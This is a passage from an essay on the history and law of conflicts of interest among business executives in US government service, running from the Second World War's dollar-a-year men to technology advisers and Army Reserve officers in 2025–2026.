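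The unions wanted a remedy that neither side had proposed: seating workers' representatives beside the businessmen on the planning boards. This would have added people with a different outlook without requiring anyone to resign. Union officials had interests of their own, but they had no reason to protect a manufacturer's peacetime sales unless their members' jobs depended on those sales, as they did in some consumer industries. Nelson asked munitions plants to set up joint committees of managers and workers to raise output. *Business Week*, as excerpted in *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production* (Roland, 1942), thought he intended these committees partly to divert the unions from their larger demand.

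### Robert Guthrie's resignation

Within two months of the hearing, the committee had a witness from inside the Board, Robert Guthrie, whom Roland identifies as head of its textile division. Guthrie resigned in the early spring of 1942, and a couple of his assistants left with him. TIME's *The Pain and the Necessity* reports that he accused the Board's dollar-a-year men of generally slowing the war effort.

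Roland gives a different reason for Guthrie's resignation. In *The Militant*, a Trotskyist weekly, he wrote on March 21 that Guthrie was protesting against the owners of textile mills and leather-goods firms, who would not cooperate honestly, and expressly not against his superiors. This suited Roland's thesis that no government could plan production while private owners held the factories. TIME's version is more likely to be right, because the committee's own inquiry dealt with officials and the Bureau of the Budget's history also attributes the resignation to slow conversion in several consumer industries. The two complaints are compatible, since a mill owner who does not want to convert can resist much more easily if the official he deals with sympathizes with him.

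Roland also describes Guthrie as a former sewing-machine monopolist. If so, the charge against the businessmen came from another businessman, who could not easily have been accused of misunderstanding how companies work. His background would also weaken any simple version of the committee's theory, because his career in industry had not stopped him from wanting faster conversion.

The committee concentrated on the Consumers' Durable Goods Branch, which dealt with long-lasting household products. The manufacturers of these products had the most to lose from switching to war production. A textile mill could often change from civilian cloth to uniforms on the same looms, but a company that stopped making washing machines had to find a different product, new tools and a customer in the Army.

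Several of these industries were already changing when Guthrie left. Victory reported in its February 10 issue that the typewriter industry was the latest to begin switching to guns and ammunition. On March 23 the price administrator set maximum retail prices for new typewriters and for household goods that had become scarce: refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, stoves, ranges, washing machines, ironing machines, radios and phonographs. War needs had by then "drastically curtailed or completely suspended" production of all of them, according to Victory.

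The government had cut back the main household appliances within about a week of Guthrie's resignation becoming public, so this appears to be a good answer to him. But the phrase covers both stopping production and only reducing it. A radio factory that has stopped production has released its copper and workers, while one that has only reduced it may still be using much of both. Neither has converted until it is making something for the war. An official could truthfully report that he had curtailed an industry while most of its machinery was still making the old product or standing idle.

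The Board's own schedule also gives the accused officials a partial defence. In early February, Nelson had allowed six months for conversion. *WPB Realigns for Peak Production* (1942), published in the bulletin Victory, reported in mid-July that curtailing civilian production was about finished and that most war goods were in production. That was roughly five months into his timetable, so the program as a whole was not late. But a burst of limitation orders had followed Guthrie's resignation in the spring, and nobody can know whether the Board would have met the schedule without his resignation. Guthrie may also have thought the schedule itself was too slow.

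### What the committee found

The committee examined Guthrie's charges in part 8 of its report. A sequel, *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942), set out the changes the committee thought the Board needed to complete the conversion.

By June the committee had concluded that the executives were "unable to divorce themselves from their subconscious gravitation to their own industries", according to the Senate Historical Office, which relies on a *New York Times* report of June 19. The committee suggested that these loyalties had delayed maximum war production. It had made nearly the same argument in January, but now applied it to a particular program and set of industries.

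The committee found delay and attributed it to bias. It did not find self-dealing, in which an official uses his post to benefit himself or his company. To prove self-dealing, the committee would have needed to show, for example, that a man on leave from a radio company had postponed an order on radios after learning that his company had a warehouse full of unfinished sets. The word "subconscious" almost rules out self-dealing, because self-dealing is deliberate.

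The committee's conclusions about the men running the conversion program included nothing like the deliberate wrongdoing it found evidence of at Wright Aeronautical, a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary that made aircraft engines. Wright employees described how managers misplaced the paperwork on bad parts to pass them off as good. An Army official testified that three engines on the loading dock, supposedly ready to ship, were taken apart and found unfit for any airplane. The War Department later sued the company and named ten executives as having conspired to defraud the government, according to the Levin Center.

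Delay is easier to prove than bias, but proving it still requires showing that an earlier date was feasible. An order to stop making refrigerators on April 30 was late only if the industry could have stopped on March 31 without leaving the plants useless. The Board's own Planning Committee gave Guthrie his best support on this point, but its agreement with him about policy did not show why conversion had been slow.

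In January, by Howe's account, the committee had given other reasons for earlier delays, blaming red tape, shifting responsibility and inadequate powers at OPM. It excused Roosevelt because OPM had never asked him for anything better. Truman had been harder on the President the previous August, when he conceded to Senator Arthur Vandenberg that the White House was to blame for the poor organization of the defense program. An agency that lacks authority will be slow even if its staff are loyal. But by the spring of 1942 Nelson had all the authority he needed, so his branches could no longer use that excuse. Bias is therefore a more plausible explanation for delays during Guthrie's months at the Board than for those in 1941.

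The London *Economist* had meanwhile noticed the same problem in Britain. In a passage of March 28 that TIME quoted, it wrote of businessmen in government posts who, faced with a painful necessity, would "see the pain more clearly than the necessity". It considered this only human in a man whose whole life "has been and will be in the trade". The remark suggests that the American system of token salaries was not the underlying cause. It also describes the problem more precisely than the committee did. An appliance executive knew by name the dealers who would close and the towns that would lose their payrolls, but he had probably never met the people waiting for the steel.

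Nelson realigned the Board on July 8, three weeks after newspapers reported the committee's findings. *Victory* presented the change as a way to tie military and economic strategy together now that most of the conversion was done, and did not connect it with the senators. They may have added to the pressure for it, but the Board already had reason enough to reorganize because it was moving from conversion to a new job.

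### Judgments on the committee

Most assessments of the committee as a whole have been favourable. TIME called it one of the most useful government agencies of the war. The Levin Center credits it with saving the government $10 billion to $15 billion, at a cost of less than $1 million over seven years, and the Senate Historical Office also puts the savings in the billions. These estimates are necessarily loose, because much of the saving is waste that contractors would otherwise have committed. They also rest more on the committee's work on camps, contracts and defective equipment than on anything it did about dollar-a-year men, whose terms of service it failed to change.

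The historian Alonzo Hamby thinks that what Truman wanted for small business was impossible. In a passage the Senate Historical Office quotes, he writes that the idea of reaching full efficiency through tens of thousands of small enterprises "was never feasible", and that the war inexorably made big manufacturing bigger. If he is right, the men at OPM who preferred large contractors were often correct, whatever their reasons, and the share of contracts going to large firms is poor evidence of bias. But the committee had also accused them of leaving large companies' plants on civilian work, and the slow conversion of the consumer industries supports that charge.

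Other critics accused the committee of avoiding controversies. According to the Historical Office, these included an allegation by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated in hiring.

The committee was also gentler with a fellow senator. In 1942 a primary opponent accused Albert "Happy" Chandler of Kentucky of accepting a large swimming pool, built with scarce steel and brass, from a war contractor. The committee reported "no evidence in any way indicating" that Chandler had tried to help the contractor, who was his friend. Critics called this politics. The committee had asked whether Chandler did anything in return for the pool, but it had considered the dollar-a-year men's company salaries objectionable in themselves, without asking whether the men did anything in return.

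## Unpaid executives since 1950 and the conflict-of-interest law now in force

The dollar-a-year men of the Second World War served under agency rules and a lenient interpretation of the 1917 ban on outside pay. In September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, Congress authorized the practice by statute in the Defense Production Act. The Act let the President put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate scarce materials, much as the War Production Board had. Section 710(b) let him staff this work with people "of outstanding experience and ability without compensation", known as WOCs. Agencies needed this permission because federal law generally forbids them to accept voluntary service.

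Congress also allowed the President to exempt WOCs from the conflict-of-interest statutes then in force. One was the 1917 ban on outside pay. Another made it a crime for anyone with an interest in a company's profits to do business with that company on the government's behalf. The rest dealt mainly with helping private parties press claims against the government, during federal service and for two years afterwards. A steel executive on leave could therefore keep his company salary without relying on the argument about professors that Attorney General Jackson had needed in 1940.

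### The Celler inquiry

The WOCs were still in Washington in 1955, two years after the fighting in Korea ended. Many worked for the Business and Defense Services Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department organized by industry, as the War Production Board had been. Emanuel Celler, a Brooklyn Democrat who led the House antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the WOCs on July 25. The catalogue entry for the House Judiciary Committee's *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955) lists six days of testimony that summer, mostly about the Administration's staff, and seven more in the autumn and winter on industry advisory groups.

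One of these groups was the Business Advisory Council, through which the heads of large corporations advised the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, would not open the council's files to the subcommittee, which still published its *Interim report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1955) on the council. In a letter of August 30 that the CIA (1955) has since released, a Justice Department official told the agency's general counsel that the Attorney General was coordinating departments' replies to Congress about WOCs. The official understood that the CIA might have to keep its activities secret, but he wanted copies of whatever it sent to Congress.

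The clearest conflict that Celler's subcommittee examined that autumn involved a salaried official, Peter Strobel, the Commissioner of Public Buildings. His office hired architects and engineers for federal construction, and he had kept his majority share of a New York engineering firm, some of whose clients dealt with his agency. Strobel denied favouring anyone but resigned in November. His case is a corrective to the subcommittee's emphasis on unpaid men, because his government salary did nothing to reduce what he stood to gain from his firm.

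### The disclosure rules of 1955

Congress amended section 710 on August 9, 1955, four days after the summer hearings ended. The notes to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* preserve much of what the amendment added. The government was to use full-time salaried employees as far as possible and appoint WOCs only as advisers. It could make an exception when a job required outstanding experience and nobody who had it would work full-time for a salary. Even then, the appointee could only advise on policy, and salaried officials made the decisions. The head of the agency also had to certify in writing that he had been unable to find a qualified person to take the job as a full-time salaried employee.

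The amendment also required each WOC to list publicly in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, every company in which he was an officer or director or owned stocks, bonds or other financial interests. He also had to list interests he had given up in the sixty days before his appointment, and report changes every six months. The Civil Service Commission was to survey the appointments at least once every three months. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10647, issued that November, put the new requirements into effect and repeated the duty to file these disclosures.

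A small nickel refiner could now read that the man advising on nickel owned stock in its largest competitor. Under Donald Nelson's wartime rules, the refiner would have had to rely on the Board to find and deal with the conflict. But the statement did not make the man sell his stock, and the amended section still exempted him from most of the conflict statutes. The exemption no longer covered negotiating contracts with his own employer or acting on its individual applications for relief. It still covered his salary if the money came from the employer he had when he was appointed. The catalogue entry for the *Interim Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1956) still calls these appointees "formerly dollar-a-year men", and the way they were paid had hardly changed.

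Congress has since weakened the system's public disclosure rules. A 1992 amendment replaced the published list of holdings with a notice giving the appointee's name, agency, title and private employer. The appointee now reports his finances confidentially to the agency, unless his post already requires a public report. In 2009 Congress reduced the quarterly survey to once every two years. It also deleted the exemptions from the conflict statutes and a sentence telling agency heads to avoid conflicts "to as great an extent as possible".

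### Section 710 in late 2026

Section 710 is in force but will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It falls under the Defense Production Act's general expiry clause, which set the date at September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. The Congressional Record shows that the House took up the final bill, with the same division of extensions, on September 1. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it the next day.

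The same extension covers the executive reserve, a pool of people from private life who train in advance for executive posts in an emergency. Congress authorized the reserve in 1955, but that authority does not mean a trained reserve exists today. Since 2009 the President has had to determine that there is a national defense emergency before employing its members.

A bill that would extend the act to 2031 would also revise the reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), "private persons with unique expertise" could volunteer, train in reserve units and work temporarily for the government. The bill does not define this phrase. The units could report to a new subcommittee on emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding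 it to the annual defense bill in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

A new conflict-of-interest rule in the bill would deny the act's financial incentives to any company in which the President, the Vice President, a member of the Defense Production Act Committee or one of their close relatives held at least 20 percent of a class of shares. The rule would not cover a reservist with a large holding in a company he advised on, and few executives of large public companies own close to 20 percent.

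If the act lapsed, as it did in October and November 2025, agencies could still bring in unpaid consultants under other laws. The ordinary conflict statutes would apply to those consultants whether or not the act was in force.

### The 1962 reform

The Supreme Court decided a case involving an unpaid executive a year before Congress rewrote those statutes. Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president of the First Boston investment bank, advised the Bureau of the Budget in 1954 on a proposed private power plant near Memphis. The government paid his expenses but no salary. He kept his position at First Boston, which then became a likely choice to arrange the plant's financing and later arranged it. The government cancelled the contract, and the power company sued to recover almost $1.9 million it had spent.

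In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the Court refused to enforce the contract because Wenzell had taken part in negotiating it and his bank, First Boston, could expect to profit from it. The statute was meant to prevent temptation as well as corruption, so it did not matter whether Wenzell had been corrupt, whether the government had lost money, or that First Boston had waived its fee. Three justices dissented, partly because Wenzell's superiors knew about his position at the bank and kept using him.

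Critics thought the old laws were too strict in some places and too loose in others. A committee of the New York City bar argued in 1960 that the laws kept useful part-time advisers out of government. Some dated from the Civil War, when few people did occasional work for a federal agency, and they could stop a lawyer who advised one department for ten days from representing clients before any other. In October 1962 Congress replaced most of them with the sections of the criminal code that apply today. It created a category of temporary staff who faced lighter restrictions, and ended the old statutory exemptions for people in the executive branch. The exemptions printed in section 710 were therefore no longer in effect when Congress deleted them in 2009.

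### An executive on leave today

Suppose a vice-president of a company that makes military batteries takes a year's leave to join the Defense Department. Her new office plans the supply of batteries and the materials in them. The company pays her $600,000 a year and has promised to take her back. She also owns $2 million of its shares, which cost her $400,000.

Section 208 of title 18, the main conflict statute, forbids her to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if she knows that it affects her financial interests. The law also treats certain others' interests as hers, including those of her husband, her minor children, any organization where she is an officer, director or employee, and any organization with which she is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about one. Her company is covered even if she sells all her shares, because its promise to take her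 back is such an arrangement.

She cannot award her company a contract, recommend one, or give advice about one, and must leave all of this to colleagues. She breaks the law by taking part, even if she recommends a competitor and her company loses the order.

If she resigned and asked for no promise, section 208 would stop covering the company once she had sold her shares, even if she hoped to return. Ethics regulations, which are not criminal law, would normally bar her for a year from matters in which her former employer was a party, unless her agency authorized her to take part. The bar would last two years if the company had given her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she might enter government. If she later began negotiating for a job with any company, section 208 would immediately cover that company's interests. As a senior official who files public financial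 reports, she would also have to notify her ethics office of the negotiations within three business days.

Small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the regulations, lets an official act in a matter involving specific companies if she holds no more than $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the parties. For a rule affecting a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together. She can also keep diversified mutual funds. The battery executive's $2 million is far above these limits.

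### What counts as a particular matter

Contracts, investigations and licence applications are particular matters. The regulations also include policies that focus on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons", such as the companies in one industry. Safety standards for interstate trucks are one of their examples. A change in how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax is not a particular matter, because it affects too large and varied a group.

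This is stricter than Nelson's first rule of 1942 seems to have been in practice. It would have barred the refrigerator executive at the Office of Production Management from drafting the order that stopped refrigerator production, because the order affected a single industry that included his employer.

The line is much less clear for materials that many industries use. If the battery executive recommends stockpiling lithium for batteries, she is probably dealing with a particular matter. If she helps write a general strategy for minerals, energy and manufacturing, she may not be dealing with one, although a paragraph on lithium in that strategy could be worth more to her company than any single contract. Officials can make a policy legally safer for her to work on by drafting it more broadly. Section 208 also requires that the effect on her company's finances be direct and predictable. Advice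 that makes the whole department more sympathetic to batteries may benefit the company without meeting that test.

### Waivers

She can still take part if she gets a waiver before she acts. She must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest to the official responsible for her appointment, who can then grant the waiver by deciding in writing that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her services.

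The official who appoints an executive also decides whether to grant her a waiver, and often chose her for the same experience that created the conflict. After spending months recruiting her, the official is poorly placed to judge whether her shares are too valuable for a waiver. Agencies must consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable and send it a copy of the waiver afterwards, but the waiver does not need the office's approval.

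Members of advisory committees who serve as temporary employees can receive a more lenient waiver. The appointing official only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An expert who is hard to replace may therefore receive a waiver for an interest too large to pass the ordinary test.

The public can obtain copies of both kinds of waiver, including those granted to technology appointees since 2025, but the statute does not require agencies to publish them. A person who wants a copy must apply in writing and give a name, occupation and address, and the agency may remove information exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. A competitor that does not know a waiver exists is unlikely to request it. Under the 1955 rules, by contrast, the Federal Register published an unpaid appointee's holdings without requiring a request.

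### The company's salary

Section 209 succeeded the 1917 ban on outside pay. If the battery executive accepts a federal salary of, say, $190,000, her company may not pay her the remaining $410,000 for her government work. If it did, both she and the company would commit an offence. She may stay in the company's pension, health-insurance, profit-sharing and stock-bonus plans, provided they are genuine employee benefit plans.

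But section 209 does not apply to anyone who serves without compensation, or to a special government employee, whether paid or unpaid. If she refuses the $190,000, the company can pay her the full $600,000. The ban therefore exempts an official who depends on her company for her whole living, while covering one who earns part of it from the government. Congress no doubt meant to make room for volunteers and occasional advisers, but the exception also permits almost the same arrangement as in wartime, except that the government pays the executive nothing instead of a dollar a year.

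Section 208 still applies in either case. An unpaid official must stay out of the same matters as a salaried one, which is the main way her position differs from that of a WOC in 1950. But if most of her office's work concerns batteries, strict recusal would leave her with little to do, and her agency would be under pressure to grant a waiver.

### Selling the shares

Selling her shares would remove the conflict they create, but not the one created by her promised job. Without special tax treatment, she would also owe about $381,000 on her $1.6 million gain, at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on investment gains.

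Section 1043 of the tax code, added in 1989, lets her postpone this tax. Before she sells, she must get a certificate of divestiture, in which the Office of Government Ethics determines that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with a conflict rule. She must then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or an approved diversified fund within sixty days of the sale. The new investment keeps her old cost of $400,000 for tax purposes, so she pays the tax only when she eventually sells it. Her husband and dependent children can receive the same treatment.

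The certificate does not compensate her for stock awards she forfeits by leaving the company early. For a young executive at a fast-growing firm, these awards may be worth more than the shares she already owns. The certificate also does not help her if she would rather keep her shares because she expects them to double in value.

### The 130-day employee

She might instead become a special government employee, a category for people appointed to temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. She could then work for the government two and a half days a week throughout the year and spend the rest of each week at her company.

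The status changes some of the rules and leaves others alone:

| | Salaried official | Unpaid official, full year | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay out of matters affecting her company, unless she has a waiver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company may pay her for government work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can postpone tax on a required sale | Yes | Yes | No |

Section 1043, in the last row, expressly excludes special government employees, which is odd because they are the officials most likely to keep a private job and a portfolio. If they sell assets to remove a conflict, they have to pay the tax at once, which makes recusal or a waiver more attractive. The exclusion makes sense for a scientist who advises for ten days and would not expect to rearrange her savings, but much less sense for an executive who works half the year on her own industry.

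When the agency appoints her, it must estimate in good faith how many days she will work, and the limit applies to that estimate. If it needs her more often than expected, it is supposed to review her status, but it counts the days itself and has little reason to lose her.

### After she leaves

Section 207 restricts what officials may do for an employer after they leave the government, and most of its restrictions concern contact with the government. Congress did not require former officials to stay away from the industries they had supervised.

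If the battery executive worked on a particular contract, she may never contact federal officials on someone else's behalf to influence them about that contract. The ban lasts two years for contracts that were merely under her official responsibility during her last year. A senior official also may not lobby her old department on any matter for one year, though a special government employee is exempt from this rule if she served fewer than 60 days in her final year.

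She can otherwise go straight back to the company. In most cases she can also advise its sales staff privately, even on a contract she handled for the government, as long as she does not approach officials herself or reveal protected information. A separate procurement law bars some officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year after they play certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million. It applies to officials who choose the contractor or manage the program, so one who only planned the supply of materials would probably be free to return.

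In this respect the law is more permissive than it looks. A ban on telephone calls deals with her influence after she leaves, but during her year in office she already knew who would employ her afterward. Only section 208 deals with that, and only if she and the company have put the expectation into words.

### Who enforces the law

The penalties are the same for all three conflict sections. An offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful. Fines are generally limited to $100,000, or $250,000 for a willful offence. The Attorney General can instead bring a civil case, for which the statute sets a maximum penalty of $50,000 per violation (since raised for inflation) or the amount received for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. After a final conviction, the President or an agency head may also cancel a contract connected with the offence.

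The Office of Government Ethics writes regulations, reviews disclosures and advises the ethics officials in each agency, who work for the agency's head, but it cannot prosecute anyone. Inspectors general can investigate, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case. All of these officials work in the executive branch, which also recruited the executive. A President who badly wants her to serve can have her agency waive the conflict, and his Attorney General decides whether to prosecute if she ignores the conflict. A rival battery company cannot sue under these sections, though it can protest a contract award.

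### The case for exemptions

The argument for exemptions has changed little since Nelson made it to the Truman Committee. The battery executive would give up $410,000 a year by taking the federal salary, and perhaps several million dollars in unvested stock. If she also had to sell her shares and resign, she might reasonably decline the job. The government would then hire someone who knew less about batteries and was therefore easier to clear. A waiver costs nothing, and she would still face criminal penalties if she acted outside its terms.

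The argument for an exemption is strongest for short, narrow advice. A metallurgist who spends ten days explaining why a submarine battery catches fire should not have to sell her investments, and the 1962 act was right to accommodate her. The argument is weaker for an executive who will direct an industry for a year. Much of her financial loss comes from federal pay scales and the terms of her stock awards, and the government could raise the pay for a few posts, as McAdoo did for the railroads. The certificate of divestiture has already dealt with most of the tax problem. An exemption is cheaper for the Treasury, but it leaves the company paying the official, and only companies that can afford to lend an executive will do so, which means small manufacturers will seldom have anyone in the office.

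Nobody has a good count of the executives who refused federal posts because of these rules. One prominent case suggests that some will accept them. In 1953 the Senate Armed Services Committee would not approve Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, as Secretary of Defense until he agreed to sell more than $2.5 million of its stock. (He was not the General Electric president of the same name who had served on the War Production Board.) Wilson objected, but he sold the shares, although he could not then defer the tax, and served for more than four years. A cabinet post is more attractive than a job in a supply office, so his decision is weak evidence of what the battery executive would do.

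Wilson's hearing also showed that selling his stock would not change how he viewed General Motors. When a senator asked whether he could make a decision that hurt the company, he said he could, but that he could not conceive of one, because he had always thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, "and vice versa".

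## Technology executives in federal posts, 2025–2026

The second Trump administration has brought technology executives and investors into government on easier terms than the Senate gave Charles Wilson of General Motors in 1953. Most have kept their companies, their jobs or large parts of their portfolios, and the government has relied on recusal, waivers and limited job descriptions to manage conflicts of interest. They have advised the President or the Army, cut agencies, or worked on the government's computer systems. They most resemble the dollar-a-year men of the Second World War, since none has run his own company on the government's behalf, as the steel presidents did in 1952.

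### Elon Musk

On February 3, 2025, the White House confirmed that Elon Musk was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days a year. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House effort to cut federal spending and staff. According to Fortune (2025), he was not on the government's payroll and had ties to six companies (Tesla, SpaceX, X, the Boring Company, Neuralink and xAI). He was still chief executive of SpaceX, which had received about $3.3 billion in unclassified federal revenue over the previous twelve months, according to Defense One's *Ethics concerns surround Musk's dual role as defense CEO, federal employee* (2025).

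Because Musk was unpaid, his companies could lawfully pay him, but section 208 still barred him from matters affecting their finances unless he had a waiver. NBC Los Angeles reported that when NBC News asked about a waiver, the White House Counsel's office replied that it had "no disclosures responsive to your request". This leaves open whether he had one, because some ethics documents become public only weeks later and the press office did not answer the question directly.

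The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended Musk's role by saying that he had committed to recuse himself and that President Trump would not allow conflicts, according to NBC News' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk and potential conflicts*. She also said that hiring special government employees for their outside experience was standard practice.

Recusal was unlikely to work well in Musk's job. Rep. Larson's office listed five agencies that regulated Musk's businesses, among them the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses rocket launches. If DOGE had proposed cutting a tenth of that agency's staff, the cut might have delayed SpaceX's launches or spared the company some inspections, even if nobody at DOGE had mentioned SpaceX. Musk could have left the decision to a colleague, but that colleague would have been working for him.

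Democratic members of Congress made more serious charges. Senator Adam Schiff (2025) wrote to the Office of Government Ethics that Musk "may have violated" the criminal conflict statute unless he had received a waiver in advance. Schiff also asked whether Musk had filed a financial disclosure. In a letter of May 1, House Oversight Democrats (2025) accused Musk of redirecting billions of taxpayer dollars to his own financial interests. Senator Warren's office reported, in a review of his 130 days in office, that his wealth had risen by more than $100 billion since the election. These are allegations by political opponents, not findings. The increase in his wealth is also weak evidence of a conflict, since it covers the months before he took office and share prices rise for many reasons.

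Larson supported the Ending DOGE Conflicts Act, a bill meant to fix a weakness in the law. It would have required every government employee who owned, controlled or ran a federal contractor to file a financial disclosure, and moved decisions on waivers to the Office of Government Ethics. According to Larson's office, the White House had said that Musk alone was responsible for policing his own conflicts. If so, he had more freedom than the dollar-a-year men of 1942, whose chief set the rules for them.

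### David Sacks's waivers

The terms of David Sacks's appointment as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency are much better documented. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in young technology companies. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the administration had reduced the role because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks wrote in December 2024 that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half the working days in a year is about 130, the most that a special government employee can be expected to serve.

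The White House granted Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Weiss (2025), citing an ethics memo, reported that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings before the first waiver, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks personally. He kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies that he could not easily sell. According to the waiver, which Warren quoted, these stakes made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. The White House accepted that his work could change their value but found them "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity, the statutory test.

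Measuring a conflict of interest as a percentage of a billionaire's investments can make a large stake look small. If Sacks's investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, far above the $50,000 exemption for industry-wide matters. The White House's reasoning has some merit, because a man with $962 million in other investments has less need to protect $38 million than someone whose whole savings are at stake. But he would still gain $38 million if his advice helped those companies double in value.

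The AI waiver left David Sacks with more investments, although he sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and xAI, among others. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) described him as an exception among special government employees because he still had hundreds of technology investments. The newspaper counted 708, including 449 in companies with ties to AI, according to a summary by TheWrap. It could not calculate their total value because his public filings did not give the value of his remaining holdings. The count therefore shows how many companies could benefit from his advice but not how much he stood to gain, which could depend mostly on a few large holdings.

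The Times also alleged that Sacks had given technology executives access to the White House and supported policies that could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had advocated for months, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

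Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. In the text that Warren quoted, however, the White House wrote only that it had consulted the office and that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", which in this case was the White House itself. Warren asked the office what it had recommended.

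Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", which he thought gave too much weight to industry growth and too little to public safety. Even if Sacks had sold all 449 holdings, he would probably still have opposed the state laws, because he had spent his career watching small companies struggle with regulation. The Truman Committee made much the same argument about the dollar-a-year men. Neither argument shows that the policy was wrong, and many people without AI investments also want a single national law.

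In September 2025, Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues asked whether Sacks had already exceeded his 130 days, but they had not established that he had (Sen. Warren's office, 2025). He left the post in March 2026, about fourteen months after the inauguration, saying that he had completed his 130 days. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the days were not consecutive. Working more than 130 days would not by itself have proved a violation, because the limit applies to the agency's estimate of the days he would work.

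### Lieutenant colonels from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir

In June 2025 the Army Reserve directly commissioned four technology executives into a unit called Detachment 201. They entered as lieutenant colonels, an unusually high rank for new officers, Task & Purpose reported. The four were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

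The four technology executives whom the Army made lieutenant colonels kept their civilian jobs. 1A's *Why The U.S. Army Made Four Tech Executives Lieutenant Colonels* (2025) quotes the Army's hope that they would inspire other technology workers to serve "without leaving their careers". Unlike the railroad presidents whom the Army put in uniform in 1950, the new officers advise senior officials and have no authority over their own companies.

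The Army based its defence on this difference. "They're not making acquisition decisions, they're not senior decision-makers," its spokesman Steve Warren told reporters, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). He added that the Army had no interest in favouring a company. The Army also told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would try to prevent conflicts between the officers' duties and the companies they still worked for.

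This answer is weaker than it sounds, because section 208 covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions. Suppose an officer whose company sells data software advises a general to put all the Army's maintenance records into one system. If the Army is already choosing a supplier, he is probably breaking the law. If the Army has only begun to consider how to manage its records, his advice may be too general for the statute to cover, yet it could help his company more than recommending its bid would. The general may also have asked him because he knows what such systems can do.

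OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. The timing looked bad, but it is not evidence that Weil helped win the contract, since the company must have been negotiating before he became an officer. The Army's leaders were already well disposed to companies like OpenAI, which makes it harder to tell what difference the new officers' advice made. In May the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, had said he would count it a success if one of the largest traditional contractors went out of business within two years and the rest became stronger.

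A watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. According to Briefly, the group feared that the officers would influence contracts or share inside information with their companies. The request is an allegation, not a finding. Inside information is a concern even if every officer stays away from contracts. An officer who learns in a planning meeting what the Army will want in two years cannot forget it when he returns to his company, and he may use it without noticing.

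The Army added three officers to the unit on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a former Reddit executive. This brought the total to seven, and Weil had left his post at OpenAI by then, according to The Next Web.

### The Tech Force and unvested stock

The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025, brings in many more people, at lower ranks. OPM wanted about 1,000 technologists in the first group, for jobs lasting up to two years, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). About 322,000 employees, including technologists, had left the government earlier that year. Most recruits were to be early-career engineers, alongside managers on leave from private companies.

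The companies supplying managers include OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Palantir and Anduril, according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*. OPM later added others, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. The partners nominate employees for government service and help those who finish the program find private jobs. OPM did not require participants to sell their stock. Its director, Scott Kupor, said, "I know the ethics lawyers hate me when I say this," but added that he thought the problems were manageable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

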